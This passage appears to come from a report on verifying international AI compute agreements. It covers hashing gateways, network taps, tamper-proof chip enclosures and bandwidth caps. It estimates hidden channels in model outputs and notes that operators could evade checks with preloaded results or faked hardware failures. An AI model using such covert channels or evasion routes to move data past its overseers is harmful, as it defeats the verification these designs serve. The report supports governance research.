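The verifier learns whether the hashes match but doesn't see the text. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. Each side can check the other's equipment in a similar way.

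The random numbers for the headers come from a digital coin flip, so neither the operator nor the verifier can choose them. Suppose the operator's device commits to 0110 and the verifier's to 1010 before either reveals its number. The gateway compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1100.

Inspectors must be sure that no other cable, radio or storage device carries data out of the building. The operator must trust the verification facility with its model and its customers' text.

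Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for clusters that answer users' questions, but it could also reveal pooling. If an operator openly sent out a model update, the gateway would record its hash, and no user's question would reproduce it. The verifier would find the update only if it selected that hash to check. At their estimate of 40 GB/s for a cluster of 100,000 chips, a daily 140 GB update would be only 0.004% of the traffic. If all the hashes cover equal amounts of data, checking 10,000 at random would find the update about 33% of the time, and checking 100,000 would find it 98% of the time. The gateway provides evidence after the transfer but does not block it.

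An operator could still hide some information in the model's answers. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and rerunning them on other hardware can give slightly different results, so the verifier must tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these could hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 Mb/s, three times the rate of the daily model exchange in the table.

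This worst case assumes that every chip is busy answering questions, which leaves none for training. Suppose a tenth of the chips trained the 70-billion-weight model instead, at 400 TFLOP/s each. The hidden channel would carry 36 Mb/s, so sending an update at 4 bits per weight would take more than two hours. In that time, the 20,000 training chips would complete about 37,000 steps of four million tokens each. The channel could leak a finished model within hours but would be poorly suited to joint training.

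More exact reruns would shrink this channel. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work, including software released by DeepSeek, that makes a model's output identical on every run under fixed conditions. Faked hardware failures are a much smaller concern, at about 1,000 bits per day. The gateway does not limit hidden information in incoming traffic, so an ungoverned group might still send its results to the governed one.

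### Taps inside the cluster

Other proposals also use equipment outside the chips. Cankaya and colleagues build on the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues (2025), which also commit a cluster's operator to a record of its traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps that can sit deeper in the cluster, between racks, servers or even individual chips. The taps record random samples of the data and of the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate.

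The verifier would rerun some of these programs on a small "trusted cluster". It would supply and secure the cluster's chips, while the operator would control what information leaves the cluster. The verifier would then compare the samples with the code the operator declared. Baker and colleagues call this comparison an unsolved problem.

A tap between servers would handle about 100 GB/s, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only samples. A tap between chips would capture more, but engineers would have to modify proprietary links that carry terabytes per second. Baker and colleagues also point out that taps cannot read encrypted traffic, and the chips in a pod encrypt everything they send each other. To use taps on a pod, the operator would have to disclose the keys to chips under its own supervision or turn encryption off.

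Taps work well alongside another check, in which the verifier reruns short sections of the declared training between two saved checkpoints. If an outside group contributed, the declared data would not reproduce the recorded weights. But if exchanges are rare, the discrepancy might appear in only one step in 500, and rerunning 100 random steps would have an 18% chance of finding it. For a similar problem, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every section, and one test they list checks for sudden jumps in the weights. They also warn that an operator's code might pass such checks by loading results computed earlier, so the verifier would also have to inspect the code and data.

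### Secrecy, false alarms and trust

Even hashes can reveal secrets if each one covers too little data. If a hash covers a single token, a verifier can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess sensible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing messages in larger groups.

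Storing the messages is affordable. For 100,000 chips, the estimated upper limit is 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Keeping customers' conversations for that long may be a bigger objection than the price.

The rerun method behind the 0.1-bit estimate has a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, so a million checks of honest output would raise about 100 false alarms for someone to investigate. A false alarm in a FlexHEG enclosure, however, could destroy a working chip. If one enclosure in 1,000 misfired each year, the 16,384-chip cluster would lose about 16 chips a year. That loss is tolerable, but an enemy who learned to trigger the sensors remotely could disable a whole cluster. Petrie and colleagues list protection against such large-scale attacks among their requirements.

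Rival states would also have to trust equipment that one of them may have made. *Part II* suggests putting processors from three manufacturers in each unit and following the majority. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs, scan the finished devices and take some apart. These measures don't guarantee that an enclosure can resist a government that owns the chip, and *Part II* concludes that state attackers can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, although the cost per chip is unknown.

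The power to block a chip is more politically sensitive than the power to monitor it. If FlexHEG required a fresh licence every few months, the issuers would have the same kind of power over customers as those who authorise pods. Petrie and colleagues propose that owners always be allowed to return to a minimal set of rules, such as a cluster-size limit. Taps and gateways give the verifier evidence but no power to block chips, so someone has to decide how to respond to a violation.

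### How close each design is

A bandwidth cap is the closest to being ready for use, because it doesn't require new chips. It still needs physical control of every exit and an agreed limit for each type of pod.

Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated the gateway in software, at about 39 Mb/s, and they write that the complete design still needs testing. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. Other researchers have built devices that clean message headers at 100 Gb/s, and optical splitters are ordinary commercial products.

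Server-level network taps may become practical before analysis of the traffic they record does. Full coverage could require one device per chip, or millions in total. Baker and colleagues expect wide margins of error, so taps would suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

FlexHEG offers the most control over the host path, but its full form would take the longest to deploy. *Part II* set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. It also estimates that protected chips would replace the others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work began in late 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and colleagues planned a prototype costing less than $5,000 per unit, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

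Fitting the secure processor into a replacement network card would be quicker, since the card could work with existing accelerators. But the card would cover the host path only if the server had no other way to send data out.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work the most readily available checks. How well these checks work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. These methods don't require interpreting the traffic, and they could reveal a joint run even if its exchanges were small enough to stay under a cap.
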